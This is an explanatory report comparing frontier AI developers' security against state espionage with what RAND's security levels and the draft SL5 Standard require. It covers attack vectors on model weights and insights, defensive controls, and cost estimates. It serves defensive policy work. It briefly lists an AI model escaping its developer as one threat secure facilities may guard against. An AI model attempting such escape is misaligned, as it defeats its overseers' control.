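# Measuring the gap between frontier AI developers' security spending and what defence against states requires

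## What is being compared, and on what scale

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are highly vulnerable to hackers working for states and stand at or just below the third of five security levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Such a rating measures how well the companies are protected, not how much they spend on security, what it would cost to keep a determined state out, or whether more money would achieve that.

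A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Much of what makes these companies valuable is information, which a thief can copy without removing the original and perhaps without the owner noticing. Foreign spies are trying to steal it, and the companies have begun to treat this as an intelligence problem. For example, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

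### What a state would steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND argued for protecting the weights first because all the expensive inputs go into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model without stealing it takes computing power, data and methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only the architecture (the model's structure before training), which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the finished model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

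Theft also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. A company that offers its model as an online service can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that people who hold the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines without sharing any data with the developer, and that misuse becomes harder to monitor. NTIA was writing about weights that companies publish, but the same applies to stolen weights. The developer cannot patch or recall them. Newer models will eventually surpass the stolen one, but it will keep the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

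Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model. They include ways of designing and training it, improving it after training, and running it faster or getting better answers out of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. It cites a figure that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times the computing power for the same result (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

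A stolen insight, such as a training method, can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the thief a single working model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each generation of language models they trained far more usable. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen method, though one without them could still sell it. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon somebody else finds the same thing or something better.

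The two assets also need different kinds of protection. Weights run to terabytes and can be kept on a small number of monitored servers. An insight can be short enough to say aloud. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND's 2024 levels cover only weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a separate set for insights. They accept that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. A claim that a company "is at level 3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the asset.

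### RAND's attackers and defences

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, to build its scale. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the attackers' number, skill, time, budget and initial access. Each class has a security level (SL) with the same number, and defences meet that level if they would stop attacks in that class.

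| | Attacker class (OC) | People and time | Budget for the operation, up to | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | $1 million | Likely stops syndicates or insiders |
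| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Likely stops most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the capabilities of those below it. OC3 is unusual in covering attackers as different as a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

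States run both OC4 and OC5 operations, but the two classes differ greatly. OC4 operations are routine for a major intelligence service, and the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 of them a year. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years against one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Those people have experience in cybersecurity, in recruiting and running human sources, in physical operations and in other relevant professions. They can draw on infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades, as well as legal cover, the ability to intercept communications networks and other state resources. Only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most are OC5. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so even a very rich state could not pay for many billion-dollar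 operations at once.

The $1 billion covers a single operation and excludes what the state has already built. RAND points out that an attacker with existing tools can mount another attack for much less than the full cost of developing them. The figure is also not an estimate of what a developer must spend to reach SL5, because the cost of a defence is not tied to the budget of the attack it has to stop.

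RAND's experts also estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed at each of 38 kinds of attack. The assumed victim is an average technology company with basic defences, plus whatever specific defence the attack has to overcome. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker a real step closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. Placing an agent among the target's new hires has at most a 20 per cent chance of success for an OC3 attacker, 40 to 60 per cent for OC4 and more than 80 per cent for OC5. For getting into an isolated network, with little or no outside connection, the estimates are 20 to 40 per cent for OC4 and 60 to 80 per cent for OC5. The estimates date from 2024, and they are least certain for OC4 and OC5, the classes that cover state attackers, because the experts agreed much less about those than about the weaker classes.

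SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard state operations, whereas SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority ones. Neither level guarantees protection, and a defence that stops most attempts can still fail against repeated ones. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

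### Two different gaps

Someone who argues that AI companies do too little about security may be making a claim about money or a claim about protection. The claim about money concerns the spending gap:

**spending gap = C(L) − S**

L is the security level the developer ought to reach, C(L) is the yearly cost of that level, and S is what the developer actually spends on security in a year. The result is an amount of money per year, and it is negative if the developer spends more than the level costs. The claim about protection concerns the protection gap:

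**protection gap = required level − achieved level**

A developer that needs SL5 and has reached SL3 has a protection gap of two levels. But the levels are ranks, and one step does not represent a fixed amount of security. The ceiling on the attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

Both formulas depend on a judgement about which level a developer needs, and RAND deliberately leaves that open. RAND says it depends on what the model can do, whether those capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but don't say whether a company should do it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a developer and still disagree about its gap. If a company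 is at SL3, someone who thinks SL3 is enough for today's models will see no protection gap, while someone who wants SL5 will see a gap of two levels.

The spending gap and the protection gap can differ widely. Suppose Company A and Company B both need SL4, which costs a typical developer $400 million a year. Company A spends that much, so it has no spending gap. But it started only last year, its secure facilities are still under construction, and it has not finished vetting its staff. Outside reviewers place it at SL2, which leaves a protection gap of two levels. Company B belongs to a large technology group that has guarded its own data centres for many years and charges B nothing for the service. B's accounts show $100 million of security spending, a gap of $300 million, but the reviewers place it at SL4, so it has no protection gap.

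B's spending gap is in a sense an accounting artefact, since adding the group's contribution to S may remove most or all of the $300 million. But an outsider who sees only B's accounts cannot make that correction. Much the same difficulty arises with a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, because the rent includes part of its security spending. Company A has a different problem. It does not have enough time to reach SL4 this year, however its spending is counted.

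The example depends on the difference between input and outcome measures. Input measures, such as budgets and headcounts, describe what goes into security. Outcome measures include an assessed security level and the result of a test attack, in which hired specialists try to break in. The spending gap is measured in inputs and the protection gap in outcomes. To infer one from the other, an analyst has to know how reliably spending improves protection, and the historical record gives little reason for confidence that it does. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

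Outcome measures also have weaknesses. RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, but it also gives each level a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures a system would need. A reviewer can use the list to check whether a company has installed the measures, but it is harder to tell whether they would stop the attacker. RAND warns that judging real systems against the levels is difficult and contested, and it offers the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a certification standard.

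The absence of known weight thefts is weak evidence of security against attackers in the top classes, even though it would be a simpler measure. Most advanced hacking campaigns run for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

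## What protection against the most capable states requires

States' successful thefts rarely become public, so past cases alone aren't enough to work out what would stop a state. RAND instead started with the ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. Its experts estimated how likely each was to succeed, and RAND used those estimates to draw up a list of defences.

### From attacks to requirements

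RAND lists 38 kinds of attack, which it calls vectors. Each is one route towards the weights, and a real operation would usually combine several. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it even though the evidence was not public. It also included some newer vectors, mostly specific to AI, that a majority of the experts who commented thought likely.

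The vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the security system. The other five are physical entry, attacks specific to AI, attacks through suppliers, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

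The experts gave each vector a score from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5 for more than 80 per cent. RAND showed the experts tentative scores, collected corrections and then held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND overruled experts only where known cases contradicted them, for instance if someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

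Three rows from RAND's table show how the scores turn into requirements:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under RAND's rule, a defence against an attack vector belongs in the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1. Attacks through a company's suppliers pass that threshold at OC2, and reviews of suppliers' security first appear in SL2. Bribery passes it at OC3, so SL3 includes a programme against insider threats. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's physical by-products, such as electromagnetic signals, pass it only at OC4. SL4 therefore includes protection against the simplest side-channel attacks, and SL5 adds more advanced protection.

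The rule explains much of the step from SL3 to SL4 but very little of the step from SL4 to SL5. In RAND's table, 29 of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC3 and 37 do for OC4. OC5 adds only a military takeover of the site. However, OC5 attackers have a better than 80 per cent chance of success with 20 of the vectors, compared with nine for OC4 attackers. The extra requirements at SL5 therefore come mainly from the experts' judgement of how much stronger the defences must be and how many must overlap. RAND says it built the benchmarks through repeated consultation, without a strict formula.

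### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a selection of what RAND adds at each of the top three.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure use | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
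| People | Strict caps on access; two people approve changes to sensitive code | No personal devices near the weights; occasional integrity tests of employees | Supervision of everyone who has physical access |
| Suppliers | An inventory of all software; suppliers as secure as the company itself | Only approved applications; source-code audits of hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
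| Computing hardware | Dedicated devices | Confidential computing; specialised hardware for every external interface | Mathematical verification of key components |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Outside yardstick | US rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified data | FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

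The number of layers doubles at each step because a state may have many zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender does not know about and so has not patched. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Real layers are seldom fully independent. If one administrator can switch off several of them, for example, most of the benefit is lost.

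SL3 already changes how researchers work. Even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND offers three alternatives. Staff can use a narrow interface that the security team has approved, such as one that accepts and returns text. They can run any code they like on a machine that releases data only slowly. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At most 100 people should have access to the slow-output machines and at most 50 to the isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. Much of the software researchers now use to debug models and study their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it fits none of these alternatives.

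The protection that slow output provides depends heavily on the limit. One of RAND's examples is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak. Another example is a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A single researcher would need 83 years to extract the model, but an attacker controlling all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief can store each weight less precisely or take only some of them. An attacker with all 50 accounts could then extract the model in two months. The quota is a strong defence against one disloyal employee but a much weaker one against a state that has compromised a whole research team.

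At SL4, RAND calls for the most critical protections to be built into specialised hardware, rather than relying on software and general-purpose hardware. One of these protections is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production. SL4 also requires a security team that can find zero-days itself, includes people with experience of intelligence agencies, and has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want. The company must also vet its investors, since an investor can use financial leverage to get access.

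The SL5 rule on suppliers reverses the advice for lower levels. RAND tells companies at SL1 and SL2 to rely on established security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. At SL5 an outside supplier is a likely route of attack, so the company must build its own software and hardware or find an exceptionally trustworthy source. Building in-house is safe only if the company's engineers write better code than the industry's specialists, or at least test it as thoroughly.

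Serving customers is the hardest part of SL5 to reconcile with isolation. A model that answers queries over the internet needs some connection to it, and RAND does not believe that standard products and practices can defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommends developing something like a hardware security module for AI. Existing modules store a cryptographic key and do calculations with it inside the device, so the key never leaves. The AI version would accept prompts and return answers while keeping the weights inside. RAND left out measures that would need novel research, but several it included, like this one, still needed development. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

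### How firm the benchmarks are

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were more basic. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, which would make most of the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 a waste of money and researchers' time. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case even a company that installs every measure would remain exposed to one.

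Experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly over limits on output, which some considered highly effective and cheap and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. They agreed more on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which contribute most to security, so it is difficult to say how much protection a company loses by leaving one out.

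The scores behind the benchmarks have a similar weakness. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage over criminals. RAND suspects that its estimates are, if anything, too low, because experts cannot score attacks they have never heard of. It also assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Defence would be considerably harder for a company whose own government spies on domestic firms.

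The benchmarks are still the most detailed public account of what a large group of specialists thinks necessary. A company that falls well short of one has reason to doubt that it has reached the security level the benchmark describes. But RAND expected the benchmarks to need correcting over time.

### The SL5 Standard

A company that wanted to build SL5 would need detailed specifications for its buildings, chips and staff vetting. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force describes an effort to supply them. The group is a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology and brings together people from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and government. It aims to enable American AI companies to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

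In March 2026 the group released a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), which gives the period as six months and the target as 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, though being listed does not mean they endorse all of it.

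The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's controls and adds instructions for a particular use. The web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, has 43 controls in 10 families, ranging from access control to supply-chain risk. NIST did not produce this overlay, but it has a separate project to write overlays for AI systems. An outline from that project (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation already meets the catalogue's moderate-impact baseline. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build on the much stricter requirements that the US Defense Department sets for classified cloud systems.

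The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would take. Thiergart and colleagues chose them because they have the longest lead times, and say that most controls in existing high-security baselines would also be necessary. A company cannot put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months, so it has to start on such work years earlier to have the option of SL5 in 2028.

The draft describes an isolated network on which a company would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas for every system that touches the weights directly. It is intended mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get a growing share of its model's value from its own research rather than from selling access. Focusing on internal use avoids RAND's problem with production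 models but does not solve it, because the network has no publicly accessible parts and the draft leaves open how a company could sell access to a model that needs SL5.

One control, SC-7(10), requires hardware at the edge of each enclave to cap the rate at which data can flow out, so that stealing the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs researchers need. To stay within it, a company can discard a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or send out a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model carry it out elsewhere on the network. Anything too big for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data continually. Thiergart and colleagues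 mention daily deliveries of training updates on physical media as a speculative workaround. They have not yet set a number for the cap.

Another control, SA-4, requires companies to write security features into their contracts for AI chips. The chip must be able to prove its identity, run only authorised code, and keep its memory closed to the computer that hosts it. The manufacturer has to include these features before it sends the design to the factory, so it is too late to request them once the chip is on sale. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips do not meet these requirements. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. SA-4 also requires shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

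PE-2(3) governs who may enter the rooms that house the network. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may go in unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including holders of the second-highest clearance, needs a continuous escort. To get a clearance, employees fill in a private version of the US government's security questionnaire. For the top two clearances, the company also interviews candidates and their referees, and it rescreens holders of the highest every 13 months. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

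Some other open questions are just as serious. The draft requires companies to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. The facilities would follow US rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence, but the company's own security chief or site manager would certify them. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification offers meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

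### Protecting methods as well as weights

Many of the measures that protect weights rely on the model being a very large file. They do little to protect an algorithmic insight that fits into a few lines of code. With output limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, copying out a one-terabyte model would take centuries, but a four-kilobyte note describing the insight would take 36 seconds. The insight may not be on the protected machines at all, since researchers also keep their methods in documents, on laptops and in their heads.

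Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) on 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and on the same five classes of attacker. A company first has to protect its models at an appropriate weight security level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The insight levels add further measures.

People are a bigger part of the problem for insights than for weights. In RAND's 2024 table on weights, bribery and extortion score only 1 for amateurs and opportunists. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about insights rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Even a loyal employee can give a method away in a conference talk or a conversation with friends, and no technical control will stop that.

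The main defence at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the company's knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, network separation and supplier checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could probably reach ISL3 and still look like a normal company. According to their summary, ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

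These restrictions would probably disrupt work more than weight security does. Many researchers can do their jobs without reading the weights if they have a good interface to the model. But they can't easily improve a training method they aren't allowed to know about, and a company that limits what its teams can share also loses some of the exchange that leads to new methods.

The SL5 Standard partly addresses this, because Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets to protect. But two companies aiming for SL5 could need different buildings, because the US facility rules that apply depend on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, escape by its own models and the theft of methods.

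## What state-level protection would cost

Nobody has published a full price for SL4 or SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), a proposal from the American think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), comes closest with "tens of billions in funding". SL4 has no public price of its own, even a rough one. Other public estimates give a number of years, or describe lost research speed without quantifying it.

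### The published estimates

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes that the US government make SL5 available as an option through two to three years of coordinated work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. The facilities would be developed in stages, starting with a study of whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then back small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do the main training of new ones. These sites would test the technology, and in an emergency they could house a model that turned out after training to need SL5. Full-scale construction would follow, and the "tens of billions" refers to that last stage.

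Nevo shows no calculation behind the figure. He does not say how many sites it would pay for, how large they would be, or whether it includes the AI chips. Including the chips could completely change what the figure means, because a data centre for frontier AI is very expensive even without special security. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. That implies a total value of roughly $10 billion. "Tens of billions" could therefore be the full price of a few such sites, including a small amount for security, or the extra cost of securing much larger ones. Nevo also proposes that the government own the facilities, so even an exact total would not show how much a developer would pay.

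The estimates in years are more numerous but not much firmer. The most specific is in Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to a scenario about AI in 2027, which puts the move from SL3 to SL5 for weights at about 12 months. That assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are already superhuman at cybersecurity. Dean's target is also easier than RAND's in one respect, because his SL5 has to defeat attempts to steal the weights within two months, while RAND's OC5 operations can last for years. He drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where respondents tended to think that SL5 would take top-priority government help and more than six months. For algorithmic insights, he expected level 5 only in 2028, after the leading company had cut the number of employees with broad access to its newest methods from about 2,000 to about 100.

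AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, suggests that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Its author says this is an impression from conversations with security people.

Some of the published timescales are deadlines rather than estimates of how long the work would take. In her talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said that the "massive infrastructural effort" of SL5 needs to happen in one to two years. She based that on how soon she thought human-level AI might arrive, and added that the effort was probably about three years late. The Task Force's date of 2028 or 2029 is also a goal.

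None of these estimates includes a figure for security staff. They come from a fairly small circle of people who work with RAND's levels and attend similar workshops, so they probably aren't independent. This makes their rough agreement on one to three years weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the money would buy

SL5 has no market comparable to the one for ordinary data centres, where a company can get quotes from contractors who have built many of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for sites that train frontier models. Developers therefore either treat these sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, which are hard to price in advance.

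**Facilities.** The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. It prohibits wireless equipment, and also windows unless safety codes require them. Under the US intelligence rules that the draft adapts, someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is stored in the open, and within 15 if it is in approved containers. The five-minute limit effectively requires a company to keep guards on or near the site at all hours.

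Protecting methods could multiply these costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that level 5 for insights might require several isolated buildings and perhaps living quarters on site. The company would also buy equipment for different compartments through separate channels, so that a state that compromised one supplier would not reach every compartment. Splitting the purchases would lose some of the savings from buying in bulk.

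Construction also delays the company's use of the building. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of more than $500 million for a year's delay comes from a study of permits and grid connections, but a year lost to shielding or security inspections would cost a similar site about as much. A company can avoid much of this delay by designing the security in from the start. If it adds security later, it may have to pay for both the alterations and the delay.

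**Hardware.** Chips with the right security features don't exist yet, so somebody has to pay to develop them. Nevo wants American research agencies to fund the early work until the technology functions in a realistic test setting. Turning it into a commercial product would cost more, and he doesn't say how much. AI developers have little leverage over chipmakers because only a few companies make the specialised hardware. Thiergart and colleagues describe how a developer might avoid relying on the chipmakers, by running only chip programs that it has verified cannot leak data, either singly or in combination. The developer's own engineers would have to do that work, and it may be hard.

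Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would be even slower. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) estimates that it would take years, partly because most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan. Thiergart thinks there isn't time to do this, and that other controls will have to compensate for parts nobody can fully trust.

Some hardware costs would recur. At level 4 for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a short hardware life cycle with mandatory replacement. If a company applied that rule to its AI chips as well as its laptops and servers, early replacement could easily cost more than the security features.

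**Software.** According to Nevo, a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines. Auditing all of it to the standard needed against a state would be a huge job, so it is more practical to reduce the amount of code that can access the weights. The draft SL5 Standard bans interactive programming inside the weight enclaves and requires every program that runs there to be tested and cryptographically signed. To protect insights, level 5 also calls for systems software that is mathematically proven to behave as specified.

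AI may reduce the cost of auditing software more than the other costs. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically before companies need SL5, and suggests that they start with the work AI won't help with much. An estimate for auditing software that assumes human engineers could soon be far too high, unlike an estimate for a shielded building.

Staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, since a week has 168 hours, and about five once holidays and illness are included. A rule that two authorised people must always be present therefore requires about ten people per room. The company also needs escorts, vetting officers and investigators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays and job rotation at level 4, because fraud or spying sometimes comes to light when the usual person is away. The company has to employ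 enough people to cover those absences.

A developer may also have to pay more to keep its researchers. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre, and notes that many are not US citizens, so the developer couldn't copy the government's approach to staffing.

### Slower research

Most people who have written about SL5 expect slower research to be its largest drawback, or close to it. Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as American insider-threat programmes usually do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost at a particular company, and nobody put a percentage on that cost.

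A company can develop the tools to switch SL5 on without yet operating under it, and Nevo argues that developing them does not in itself slow AI progress. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short set of suggestions for security chiefs, gives examples. A company can install the extra network cables for an isolated network and leave them unused. With employees' consent, it can record which websites they use at work and find substitutes, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Researchers would hardly notice either step, but they would notice when the company disconnected the internet. Anthropic set out in 2026 to measure how large that effect would be.

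Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from its public safety roadmap, describes plans for a "mock secure research environment". In February the company listed this among several possible long-shot security projects. It would imitate Anthropic's main work at very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical controls, to see how this affected productivity. On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had chosen this project and one other. In the first phase, it would list the necessary components and produce a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. The company warned that it might then give the project a lower priority.

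On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the deadline from 15 May to 30 September and moved the resources to a broad programme of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. In the update log of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might be developed. It had not yet published any results from a prototype, and it still planned to finish the first phase in the hope of reaching a more confident view.

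In an update on 19 October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for isolated operation and drawn up an inventory of controls, some of which it was starting to put into production. Most of the effort had gone into prototype environments, where it ran real workloads to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had prioritised other work over physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

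The update contains no percentage for lost productivity. It also contains no costs or timelines, although the first phase was supposed to analyse both. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap, so the company may know more than it has published. Any figure it has is probably too low for SL5 as a whole, because a test without the physical controls leaves out escorts, searches, windowless rooms and the loss of personal devices. A very small test can also miss delays that grow with the number of users, such as a queue for approval to move files off the network.

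October's progress also does not settle the doubt from May. A finished model can run in isolation if prompts can get in and answers can get out. Research is much harder to isolate because people constantly change the code, bring in outside data and discuss their work with other teams. Anthropic has not said whether it now thinks an isolated research network is feasible within the original one to two years.

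### Why government and attack budgets are poor guides

Governments routinely protect secrets from other states, but the available budget figures cover quite different work. Nevo would give part of the SL5 feasibility study to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing and standards. Another IFP essay puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, and the cost of all the AI-readiness work the government has assigned to it at $84 million a year or more. CAISI evaluates models and writes standards, and it has no secure data centres to build or guard. Its budget therefore gives some indication of how quickly the government could study SL5, but almost none of what SL5 itself would cost.

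RAND cites the $3.7 billion that the US Defense Department allocated to cyber operations in 2020, which is closer to what people expect state-level protection to cost. But that figure covers operations across an entire military and cannot be broken down into the cost of protecting one organisation. The department also already has cleared staff, guarded bases and legal powers that a private company would have to replace or do without.

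Nuclear weapons sites also hold information that rival states badly want, but the cost of guarding one would leave out the hardest part of SL5 for an AI company, which is keeping a large research programme productive while it is sealed off. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that only the classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, and that even these networks are not immune to attack. The unclassified research around them is not sealed off, but an AI developer's most valuable secrets are often in its research.

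RAND's $1 billion ceiling for an OC5 operation is no better a guide to the cost of defence, because an attack can cost either less or more than the measures needed to stop it. Dean thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights out of an American AI company. To prevent that, the company has to control what every cleaner, guest and employee can see, every day. But a cheap defence, such as a cap on outgoing data, can also defeat an expensive attack. Once the cap makes copying the weights impractical, a state gains nothing by spending another $100 million on that route and has to find a different one.

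If three states each spent $1 billion on separate operations, one shielded building would protect against all of them, so the cost of defence does not simply multiply with the number of attackers. But the defender has to keep paying for guards and monitoring after each operation ends.

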